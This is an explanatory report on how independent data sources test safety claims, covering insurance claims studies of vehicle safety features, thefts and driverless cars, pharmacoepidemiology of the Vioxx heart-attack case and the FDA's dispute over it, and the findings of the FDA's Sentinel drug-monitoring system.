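Auto insurers fund both institutes entirely, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. More than 100 companies belong, and together they write 94% of American liability premiums for private cars. Each pays in proportion to its premiums. A smaller group, with about 85% of premiums, also supplies HLDI with policy and claims records, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Insurers save money when cars crash less often and cost less to repair. Only members can use the database, so outsiders depend on what the institutes choose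 to publish.

HLDI matches claims to models by vehicle identification number. But the institutes have often had to ask the manufacturer which cars have a given optional feature or software update.

### Frequency, severity and overall loss

HLDI measures exposure in insured vehicle years. One car insured for a year counts as one, and so do two cars insured for six months each. Claim frequency is the number of claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, and claim severity is the average payment per claim. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1,000 gives the overall loss, which is the average payout per insured vehicle year.

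Suppose insurers cover 2,000 cars of one model for a full year and another 1,000 for six months, which makes 2,500 insured vehicle years. If they pay 150 collision claims (for damage to the policyholder's own car in a crash) totaling $750,000, the frequency is 60 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, the severity is $5,000 per claim, and the overall loss is $300 per insured vehicle year. According to *Auto insurance*, a guide by HLDI analyst Huang, the average collision loss for 2022–24 models was $604. HLDI sets that average at 100, so this model would score about 50.

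A low score may mean that the car is safe, that it is cheap to repair or that careful people drive it. Huang notes that minivans appeal to less aggressive drivers. Luxury and sports cars have fewer collision claims than most other classes, partly because their owners often have more cars than drivers. A car that sits in a garage all year still counts as a full insured vehicle year in the claim rate.

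HLDI's analysts use regression, a statistical method that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. The usual factors include the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, the number of vehicles per square mile, the model year and the deductible. The adjustments can be large. In HLDI's study of Hyundai thefts, cars in the most sparsely populated areas had 77% fewer theft claims than cars in the densest areas, and drivers over 70 had 47% fewer than drivers in their thirties.

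Analysts can't adjust for things insurers don't record, such as why someone bought an optional safety package. The driver's details are those the insurer used to set the premium, so they may not describe the person who was driving.

### Safety features that surprised the analysts

HLDI (2025) compared six bundles of safety features on Mazdas. The simplest included automatic emergency braking, and each of the others added to the one before. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) gives the results for property damage liability claims, which cover damage to other people's vehicles and property. The simplest bundle cut the frequency of these claims by 13% and the fullest by 39%.

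Driver Attention Alert, which is meant to detect a tired or distracted driver, brought no further reduction. IIHS suggests that it was active too rarely to help, since it turns on only after about 20 minutes of driving between 41 and 86 miles an hour. Automatic braking in reverse helped a great deal, because most claims come from low-speed bumps, many of them in parking lots. The study cannot isolate the exact effect of each feature, because the Mazdas with larger bundles were newer and also had better versions of the older features.

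BMW's high-beam assist was associated with an increase in insurance claims. This was unexpected, because another manufacturer's version had been associated with fewer crashes. Nobody has explained the difference, though it may come from the type of driver who buys the feature.

Severity can also mislead. Moore (2026) argues in *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* that crash-avoidance systems save drivers money even though they raise the average repair bill. The Brake Report, citing Moore's figures, says property damage claims for cars with these systems are 15% more severe but almost 40% less frequent, so overall losses are almost 30% lower. Expensive sensors can't explain the higher severity, because this coverage pays for the other person's car. The systems probably prevent mostly slow, cheap crashes, so the remaining claims cost more on average.

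### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Many older Hyundais and Kias lacked an immobilizer, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. In 2015 immobilizers were standard on 26% of the two brands' models and 96% of other manufacturers'. Theft claims for the two brands were close to the national average until 2020, then rose as videos on social media showed people how to steal the cars. In a 2021 bulletin HLDI estimated that the frequency of theft claims in Wisconsin was over 30 times higher than in 2019.

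The manufacturers began offering a software upgrade in February 2023, more than a year later. They gave HLDI the identification numbers of the eligible cars and the dates of any upgrades. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2025) compared upgraded and non-upgraded cars over 2023 and 2024, adjusting for the factors above and for the month. Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. Insurers seldom tell HLDI what a thief took, so its analysts count a theft claim as theft of the whole vehicle when the payment is close to the car's full value.

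Vandalism claims were 50% higher for the upgraded cars, probably because thieves broke in and then failed to start the engine. An analyst who looked only at thefts would have missed this cost to owners.

Owners chose whether to get the upgrade, so the 46% reduction may be partly due to more careful owners getting it. The figure could also be too low. An earlier HLDI analysis, with data to December 2023, put the reduction at 53%, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. The gap then narrowed as thefts of non-upgraded cars fell. If thieves were giving up on both brands because of the upgrade, it also protected cars without it, and the comparison understates its effect.

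Other counts confirm that thefts fell. Insurance Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) cites figures from the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body, showing that thefts of the two brands fell about 37.5% in 2024. In the same article, Hyundai says that 68% of its vulnerable vehicles had received the upgrade, whereas Huang put the share at 41% in December 2024. Scrapped cars that remain on HLDI's list could explain much of the gap. Among Hyundais still insured in December 2024, the share with the upgrade ranged from 42% to 73% by state.

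### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that Nissan's version, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes. The data covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle years, and the reductions were not statistically significant (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2020). In 2021, with more data, HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims and that ProPILOT Assist did not reduce them further.

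That result could have hidden a real benefit. Drivers use these systems mainly on highways, but the claims do not show the type of road or whether the system was on, so parking-lot bumps could have obscured any reduction in highway crashes.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, therefore used police reports from 17 states. It matched them by vehicle identification number to lists of each car's features from Nissan and BMW, and estimated mileage from odometer readings. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT had fewer highway crashes than Rogues with only the ordinary crash-avoidance features, which at first appeared to show a benefit. The study then made the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT.

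| Crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT, compared with Rogues with only crash-avoidance features | Highways | Roads at 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Both reductions were larger where the system was mostly off, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. Cicchino found no significant reduction in lane-departure crashes for BMWs. She also found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control had better emergency brakes, which may explain a drop in claims that HLDI had linked to the cruise control in an earlier study.

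Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but this doesn't prove that it has no effect. She could not tell how many of each car's miles were on highways, only 69 lane-departure crashes on those roads involved Rogues with ProPILOT, and both manufacturers have since replaced these early designs.

### Manufacturers' statistics and federal crash reports

Tesla knows when Autopilot is on, and it publishes crash rates with and without it. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. According to figures Cicchino cites, interstates accounted for 26% of miles driven in the US in 2021 but only 10% of crashes. At those rates, a car driven only on interstates would crash about a third as often per mile as one never driven on them, even if neither used Autopilot. Cicchino also cites a 2024 paper by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's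 figures for highway driving and found a smaller difference than Tesla had reported.

Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported that IIHS president David Harkey told Reuters in March 2024 that claims data showed no reduction from automated-driving systems. His statement was too sweeping. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018) reported that HLDI had linked Autopilot to fewer collision claims on the Model S, though not to fewer claims for injury or damage to others.

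Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It designed the requirement to find defects, and companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drove. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicates before they could compare these reports with human crashes. They then dropped cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Many of the others were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

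| Source | Measure of driving | Who supplies that measure | Shows whether the system was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLDI's claims data | Insured vehicle years | Insurers | No |
| Cicchino's police reports | Estimated miles | Odometer records | No |
| Tesla's statistics | Miles | Tesla | Yes |
| Reports to NHTSA | None required | The operator, if it volunteers | Yes |

Like owners' complaints, crash reports can prompt an investigation even without the data, such as miles driven, needed to calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (April 2026) reported that NHTSA was escalating its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after a series of crashes.

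### Waymo and Swiss Re

HLDI's database leaves out commercially insured vehicles, so it doesn't cover driverless taxis such as Waymo's. The main studies of Waymo's insurance claims come from Waymo itself and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Waymo supplied its liability claims and mileage, and Swiss Re supplied the claim rates for human drivers.

Their first study, which Insurance Journal (2023) described, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers matched by ZIP code, using over 600,000 claims from 125 billion miles of human driving. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile. It had no bodily injury claims in 3.8 million miles, which the study reported as a 100% reduction, but the sample was too small for that figure to mean much. At the rate the partners later used for human drivers, people would have had about four injury claims over the same distance. A fleet only 25% safer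 than that would still have had about a one in twenty chance of having none.

The second study covered 25.3 million miles, and Waymo (2024) reported 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 |

Both injury claims were still open when the study appeared, according to Human Progress, which reposted Waymo's account.

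These studies are only partly independent. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid, and claims usually come from people outside the company who want money. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than eightfold to hide a property damage rate as bad as a human driver's. The bigger weakness is that Waymo was a partner in the research, and outsiders can't know whether it would have published a bad result.

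IIHS's 2026 study is a better check, because the crash data came from reports that Waymo had to file and the researchers worked for insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind people report to the police, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Swiss Re's figure of 88% is consistent with the 68%, since liability claims come mainly from crashes that were Waymo's fault, while IIHS also counted those that other drivers caused.

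Even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily. Its competitors do not publish theirs. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without those companies' mileage it could not tell whether either was safer than a human driver.

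## Did outside studies of patient records catch Vioxx?

Researchers using patient records linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks in 2002. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug two years later, only after the company's own trial found the same link.

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a COX-2 inhibitor, a type of anti-inflammatory drug that doctors prescribed for arthritis because it seemed less likely than older drugs to damage the stomach. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Some 20 million people took it, and sales in 2003 were $2.5 billion, according to *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004.

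### Merck's trial and the naproxen explanation

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, at least twice what most Vioxx users took. By March 2000 Merck knew that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but that patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen.

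The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump, as aspirin does, and Merck said this effect protected the patients who took naproxen.

If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford doctor, told the senators that aspirin prevents only about 20 to 35% of them. Even if naproxen had prevented 35%, Vioxx would still have more than tripled the risk. The trial was too small to measure the fivefold difference precisely, but naproxen was unlikely to explain all of it.

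Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000, but the drug's label did not change until April 2002. In the meantime, the agency sent Merck a warning letter about a press release on the drug's heart safety. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist, told the senators that the letter called Merck's explanation "simply incomprehensible".

### Cases and controls among 1.4 million patients

VIGOR's publication in November 2000 worried David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, explained that because millions of people would take Vioxx and heart attacks are common, even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands. He arranged a study with Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that covered more than 6 million Californians. Kaiser kept records of its members' prescriptions, hospital stays and laboratory tests and added causes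 of death from state records, and Merck controlled none of these data.

Graham's team listed every adult under 85 who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001. They excluded people with serious illnesses such as cancer and anyone who had belonged to the plan for less than a year, which left a cohort of 1,394,764. In this cohort they found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, meaning a sudden cardiac death or a heart attack that led to a hospital stay. For each case, they randomly chose up to four controls of the same age, sex and region who were still under observation on the day the case fell ill. They compared the drugs that cases and controls were taking on that day.

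Epidemiologists call this a nested case-control study because the cases and controls come from one defined cohort. The controls show how common each drug was among similar people who could have fallen ill on the same day but did not. On the relevant dates, 68 cases and 196 controls were taking Vioxx, while 126 cases and 491 controls were taking its main rival, celecoxib (Celebrex). The odds ratio is 68/196 divided by 126/491, or about 1.35. With controls chosen this way, it estimates the relative risk.

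Celebrex users were sicker to begin with. In the year before, 6% of the controls taking Celebrex had been in the hospital for heart or circulatory disease, compared with 3% of those taking Vioxx. Adjusting for such differences raised the odds ratio to 1.59, so the unadjusted ratio had understated the harm.

The table gives the adjusted odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The intervals show roughly how far chance might have moved each estimate. Past users are people whose last supply of any such painkiller had run out more than 60 days earlier.

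| Vioxx dose | Compared with Celebrex users | Compared with past users |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) | 1.34 (0.98–1.82) |
| 25 mg a day or less | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) |
| More than 25 mg a day | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) |

The high-dose figures rest on only 10 cases and 8 controls, and the increase at standard doses could just about be due to chance. But naproxen users had slightly more heart disease than past users, with an odds ratio of 1.14, so the study found no sign that naproxen protects the heart, as Merck's explanation required.

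Pharmacy records miss smoking and over-the-counter aspirin use, so the team telephoned 817 of the controls and found no significant differences in either between users of the different drugs. Tablet strength was a poor guide to dose, because some patients took two 25 mg tablets a day and others cut 50 mg tablets in half. Reviewers who did not know which patients had fallen ill went through the Vioxx prescriptions and corrected the doses. The study may have been biased, because one of Graham's co-authors had consulted for Pfizer, which sold Celebrex, and for lawyers suing over Vioxx.

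### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Graham's team estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They calculated this using relative risks from two Merck trials, 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses, instead of their own odds ratios. They took the background rates, 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, from earlier studies of painkiller users.

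American pharmacies had filled 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. The published range of extra cases fits an average of about 25 days per prescription, or 1.3 million years of high-dose use and 6 million years of standard-dose use. At the lower background rate, a relative risk of 5 for high doses adds 31.6 cases per 1,000 years of use, and a relative risk of 2 for standard doses adds 7.9, for a total of about 88,000 cases. The higher background rate gives nearly 140,000.

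The estimate depends heavily on the relative risk at standard doses. Replacing the trial figures with the Kaiser odds ratios, which compare current users with past users, lowers it to between 31,000 and 49,000. An early version of the Kaiser report estimated nearly 28,000, which Graham told the senators was extremely conservative. Sandra Kweder, who spoke for the FDA at the hearing, objected that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model, and that equal numbers had died in the two arms of VIGOR. But any such estimate has to come from a model, because nobody can tell which individual heart attacks a drug caused.

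### The dispute inside the FDA

In August 2004 Graham prepared a poster for a conference in Bordeaux, concluding that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. He testified that managers from his own office and from the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him presenting the poster. By his account, the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an e-mail that he change his conclusions because the agency was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager in the Office of Drug Safety called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September.

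Graham blamed the agency's structure. The Office of New Drugs decided what to do about drugs it had already approved, and his own office could only try to persuade it.

Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told the senators that the FDA had taken VIGOR seriously from the start, consulting outside experts and funding the Kaiser study. It had also examined two placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's disease, which showed no sign of harm to the heart, and a three-month trial of a lower dose in 6,000 arthritis patients, which recorded very few heart problems. She said that agency scientists received the draft poster on 11 August and that its findings did not appear to differ from earlier studies. Graham presented the poster on 24 August and submitted his full draft report on 30 September, the day Merck withdrew the drug. Kweder considered disagreement among scientists normal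 but did not object to an independent safety office.

The two accounts mostly agree on the sequence of events. Kweder's general description of close cooperation between the offices does not settle whether managers threatened Graham. Her remark about the poster helps his case, because if his findings matched those of earlier studies, the FDA had been looking at consistent evidence for some time. In 2002 another outside study had found that high-dose Vioxx doubled the risk. A third, in 2004, had found more heart attacks than with Celebrex at both high and low doses. One study found no increase, but it had not looked at high doses separately.

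They also disagreed about how much proof of harm the FDA should require. Graham complained that the agency treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, and he compared this to refusing an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. The comparison is loose, because a statistical test at the 95% level does not give the probability that a drug is harmful. But his own estimate for standard doses, which most patients took, narrowly failed that test. Kweder replied that a regulator must also weigh benefits, and that Vioxx was the only drug of its kind proven to be easier on the stomach.

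### Why Merck's trial settled it

Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004 because of a trial testing whether 25 mg a day would prevent growths in the colon. The 2,586 patients took either that dose or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 45 people on Vioxx and 25 on the placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, the trial's final analysis, included follow-up after treatment stopped and counted 59 events on Vioxx and 34 on the placebo. The rate on Vioxx was 1.79 times the placebo rate, well within the range that the Kaiser study had given for standard doses of Vioxx compared with Celebrex.

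So the outside evidence came first and was right about the direction of the effect, but it did not settle the question. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, wrote in *Failing the Public Health* that Merck answered each new study by claiming it was flawed. According to ISPE's *The Fall of Vioxx (rofecoxib) and the Birth of Modern Pharmacoepidemiology*, a lecture from one of the research groups involved, Merck and other skeptics denied that studies of patient records could rigorously demonstrate such a risk.

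That was too sweeping, but the doubts had some basis. In the Kaiser data, Celebrex users had slightly less heart disease than past users. In December 2004, the National Cancer Institute halted a trial of Celebrex because patients taking it had 2.5 to 3.4 times as many heart attacks and strokes. The trial used high doses, which may explain the difference. The patient records may also have missed a real harm from Celebrex, in which case comparing Vioxx with Celebrex understated the danger of Vioxx.

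### How early could the records have shown the harm?

Graham's study covered prescriptions up to the end of 2001 but took nearly three years to complete. Spontaneous reports would not have been faster, because few doctors would suspect a painkiller when an elderly arthritis patient has a heart attack. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* examined the World Health Organization's database, which received its first report of a heart attack suspected to be caused by Vioxx only in the last quarter of 2003. The reports reached the researchers' threshold for a signal a year later, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

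A faster method is sequential testing, in which an analyst checks the records repeatedly as they accumulate. Each time, the analyst compares *c*, the number of heart attacks observed among a drug's users, with *μ*, the number expected if the drug did no harm. If heart attacks happen independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events. The analyst calculates how probable *c* events would be if *c* were the true average, divides this by how probable they would be if the average were *μ*, and takes the natural logarithm. This is the log-likelihood ratio:

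LLR = μ − c + c·ln(c/μ)

With 20 heart attacks observed and 10 expected, the log-likelihood ratio is 10 − 20 + 20·ln(2), or 3.86. The count is therefore about 48 times as probable if the drug doubles the risk as if it leaves the risk unchanged.

In a single check, 16 heart attacks against 10 expected would be enough to raise an alarm, because chance alone produces at least that many less than 5% of the time. But monthly checks add chances for a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a combined chance of about 19%, even though each check includes the data from the one before. If monitoring continues until the expected number reaches 20, the LLR has to reach about 3.6 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. With 10 heart attacks expected, that would take at least 20.

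The wait also depends on how harmful the drug is. A drug that doubles the risk will typically cross the threshold when the expected number is about 10, but one that raises it by 50% typically won't until the number is about 35. The formula also treats *μ* as exact. If the analyst derives it from people who are healthier than the drug's users, even a harmless drug will eventually cross the threshold.

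In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), Brown and colleagues applied a version of this test to old claims from nine health plans. They chose five pairs of a drug and a harm already known to be linked, with Vioxx among the drugs, and two pairs with no known link. The test gave signals for four of the five linked pairs, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and for neither of the others. For a drug monitored from the date of Vioxx's launch, a signal in that range would have come between June 2000 and August 2002.

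In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) reported a much earlier signal, without knowing which patients had taken Vioxx. They tracked the monthly rate of heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals. The rate first crossed their alarm threshold in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale, and fell back below it about a month after the drug was withdrawn. While Vioxx was on the market, the rate was 18.5% higher than before and after. Admissions for three other conditions did not follow the same pattern.

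But they had set the threshold to give one false alarm every 50 months on average, so an early alarm could easily have been due to chance. The increase in Boston also looks too large for Vioxx alone to have caused. Graham's highest estimate, 140,000 extra cases, is about 26,000 a year, less than 3% of the nearly one million Americans who went to the hospital with heart attacks annually.

More recent studies have used records of individual patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) analyzed British family doctors' records as they would have stood each year for the first five years after launch. A nested case-control analysis first showed a significant increase in heart attacks, strokes and heart failure three years after launch, and a case-crossover analysis first showed one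 after two years. The case-crossover design compares a patient's drug use just before the illness with their use in earlier periods, which removes the effect of anything that stays constant in a person, such as sex.

A case-crossover study can exaggerate a new drug's risk because prescriptions usually rise over time, so patients are more likely to be taking the drug later than earlier whether or not it harms them. The case-crossover estimate for Vioxx was 3.94 after two years but 1.83 over the whole period, so the early signal was probably exaggerated.

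A case-time-control study corrects for trends in prescribing by measuring them among people who did not fall ill. Moslemzadeh and colleagues report that Abbasi and colleagues used one on Danish registers and found that it could have detected the link between Vioxx and heart attacks after a year and a half, whereas a conventional cohort study of the same registers would have needed three and a half years.

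### Did hindsight choose the right drug?

All these researchers knew to test Vioxx for heart attacks because Merck had already withdrawn it for that reason. In 1999 an analyst would have had to choose among many new drugs and many possible harms. Testing 100 drugs for 10 harms each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, would produce about 50 false alarms even if every drug were safe. Brownstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The two harmless pairs in the 2007 test of health-plan claims are little reassurance, because a method with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise no alarm on either pair about 90% of the time.

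For Vioxx, though, researchers didn't need hindsight to choose which outcome to study. In 1999 the FDA's reviewer wrote that there was a theoretical concern about heart problems and that answering it would take a larger database. The VIGOR trial then pointed to heart attacks in particular. From 2000 onwards, anyone with access to pharmacy and hospital records had good reason to test whether Vioxx was linked to heart attacks, without having to choose among a thousand pairs of drugs and outcomes.

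Hindsight may have improved the methods in subtler ways. Researchers who know that a link exists can try different designs and time windows, and may prefer those that find it soonest. In the British study, comparing one-month periods instead of three-month ones lowered the case-crossover estimate from 1.83 to 1.46. An analyst in 2001 would have had to choose a design without knowing which would work.

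An early signal might not have changed much. A signal a year and a half after the American launch would have come in November 2000, the month VIGOR was published, and the FDA had received the trial's results in June. Monitoring would therefore probably not have given the first warning. But researchers could have used it to test Merck's explanation, by comparing naproxen users with people who took no painkiller, and to start measuring the risk at the doses most patients used. In 2007, the year a similar dispute broke out over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, Congress ordered the FDA to build the monitoring system that became Sentinel.

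## What has the FDA's Sentinel System found?

Sentinel has mostly helped the FDA check suspicions that arose elsewhere, and the results have usually been reassuring. From 2022 to 2024, its analyses contributed to four drug label changes and one product withdrawal, while 17 studies helped the agency conclude that it didn't need to act. These figures come from the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), which the contractor that runs the system wrote with the FDA. Over the same period, open-ended searches for unsuspected harms led to no new warnings.

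### How the FDA queries records it does not hold

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required the agency to build a system to look for drug risks in data on 100 million patients. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008, starting with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel. Full-scale operation began in 2016, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*.

Insurers and health systems, which the FDA calls data partners, hold the records. Each partner converts its records to a common format, so that a prescription or a diagnosis looks the same everywhere. FDA staff and the Operations Center design a study and write a program for it. The partners run the program on their own computers and send back summary results, such as the number of users in each age group and how many had a heart attack. If an analysis needs data on individuals, the partners first remove names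 and other direct identifiers, according to HHS, the federal health department. Because the records stay with the partners, a similar design might suit the logs that AI developers keep.

Adding up the partners' totals can mislead when a study compares two drugs. If one partner covers older people who mostly take the first drug, and another covers younger people who mostly take the second, age will confound the comparison, as in the liver-injury example. Researchers usually address this by comparing the two drugs within each partner's data and then combining the results.

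In April 2024, Sentinel's data partners had 128.7 million members who were still enrolled and generating new records. Including past members, the data covered 371 million patient identifiers and 1.3 billion person-years. There are more identifiers than Americans, presumably because people who change insurers get a new one. Each identifier covers three and a half years on average, which makes it hard to study harms that take years to appear.

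### Checking suspicions from elsewhere

From 2022 to 2024 the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 11 newly identified signals about drugs already on sale. They included inflammatory bowel disease among users of one class of diabetes drug, and self-harm among users of another class, which includes semaglutide (Ozempic). The agency has redacted the suspected harm in one signal, about hormonal contraceptives.

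Another signal began when FDA staff came across a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol for a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. Nadolol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that doctors mostly give to adults with high blood pressure or heart disease. Some beta-blockers have approved uses in children, but doctors also prescribe them to children for many unapproved uses, and the FDA knew little about how often or why.

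The agency used Sentinel to find out, and to measure how often low blood sugar occurred in children taking these drugs. It considered the results alongside spontaneous reports, other published cases and data from poison centers, then approved a warning for the whole class that covers children and anyone else who can't tell others about the symptoms. The doctors who wrote up the case had noticed the harm but lacked the exposure data that Sentinel supplied. Because the FDA weighed all this evidence together, nobody can say whether it would have changed the labels without Sentinel.

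Exposure data can also weaken a safety concern. In 2010 the FDA approved dabigatran (Pradaxa), a blood thinner, as an alternative to warfarin, and it soon received many reports of serious bleeding. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, and doctors are more likely to report it with a new drug than with one they have prescribed since the 1950s. In November 2012 the agency announced that, in the Mini-Sentinel data, new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. But in 2014 the FDA reported that, in a larger study of Medicare patients, those taking dabigatran had more bleeding in the stomach and gut than those taking warfarin, though fewer strokes, brain bleeds and deaths.

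A third alarm had a denominator but a poor comparison group. In 2019, a registry of women who had taken the narcolepsy drugs modafinil or armodafinil while pregnant showed a higher rate of heart malformations among their babies than a birth-defects program in Atlanta had recorded. The registry was small, and the women in it may have differed from mothers in Atlanta in other ways. Two Sentinel analyses showed no link between the drugs and heart malformations, and a third, in 2022, showed none with other malformations. The FDA was still reviewing the third when the assessment appeared. How reassuring these results are depends on how many exposed pregnancies the analyses included.

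### Searching without a suspicion

Since 2022 the FDA has also searched Sentinel for harms that nobody had proposed, using free software called TreeScan. Diagnosis codes form a tree, with specific conditions branching off from broader groups. The software checks every branch for an excess of diagnoses among a drug's users.

Checking whole branches of related diagnoses can reveal a harm that doctors have recorded under several codes. Suppose four related bowel conditions are each expected to occur 5 times among a drug's users but occur 8, 9, 8 and 9 times. The log-likelihood ratio, the measure of surprise used in sequential testing, is at most 1.3 for any one condition but 4.0 for the four together, with 34 cases against 20 expected.

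Testing thousands of branches would normally produce many false alarms. To limit them, the software generates a large number of artificial data sets in which the drug has no effect, searches the whole tree in each, and records the highest ratio. If analysts accept a 5% risk of any false alarm in the entire search, a branch in the real data raises an alert only when its ratio exceeds the highest ratio in 95% of the artificial sets.

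This guards against chance but not against confounding. The FDA's pilot search on semaglutide produced alerts for nausea, vomiting and constipation, which are known side effects, and for obesity and sleep apnea, which are common among people who take the drug. For erenumab, a migraine drug, the alerts included headache, COVID-19 and a category of disease affecting the brain's blood vessels. Analysts reviewed the histories of the patients behind that last alert and thought the drug was unlikely to be the cause.

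By December 2025 the FDA had searched for harms from eight products, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies. Two searches produced alerts that the agency investigated as possible new signals. It closed both before the full evaluation stage because it decided that the available information did not justify going further.

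Even if all eight products were harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about one in three, so two alerts that came to nothing are unsurprising. The searches picked up known side effects, which suggests that they can detect common harms, but clinical trials usually find those first. It matters more whether the searches can find harms too rare for a trial to detect, and eight products are too few to tell. The FDA also chose drugs with many users (at least 25,000 new users for the three pilots), and the pilots left out cancers and harms in pregnancy.

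### When the FDA must turn to the manufacturer

Under the 2007 law, Sentinel also affects when the FDA can order a company to study a drug's risk after approval. The FDA must first conclude that spontaneous reports and Sentinel's main system, ARIA (Active Risk Identification and Analysis), will not be sufficient. To order a clinical trial, it must also conclude that an observational study would not be sufficient. If ARIA is sufficient, the FDA runs the study itself.

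By the end of 2024, the FDA had judged ARIA sufficient to assess 26 serious risks of 11 drugs at the time of approval, and it had finished assessing 16 of those risks. One was serious infection in people taking ustekinumab (Stelara) for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The concern was reasonable because the drug suppresses the immune system. After seeing the results, the FDA decided the existing warning was adequate. Without Sentinel, the manufacturer might have had to do this study.

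ARIA is often insufficient for the safety concerns that the FDA raises. Sentinel System (2024), a presentation by the program's staff, cites a review that found it insufficient for 197 of the 330 concerns raised from 2016 to 2021. From 2022 to 2024 it was insufficient for another 134, of which 125 came up before the drug's approval. These counts probably make Sentinel look worse than it is, because the agency generally records its reasons only when it orders a company to do a study, which is usually when a drug is new and the questions about it are hardest.

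The Operations Center lists the causes for 2022 to 2024, leaving out concerns about harm to pregnancies or newborns. One concern can have several causes.

| Why ARIA was insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Too little structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Billing codes cannot identify the condition properly | 43 |
| Nobody has validated a way of identifying it from codes | 25 |
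| The information is only in free text, such as doctors' notes | 25 |
| Too short a period of observation | 25 |
| The study needs a link to other data | 21 |
| No record of over-the-counter drugs | 9 |
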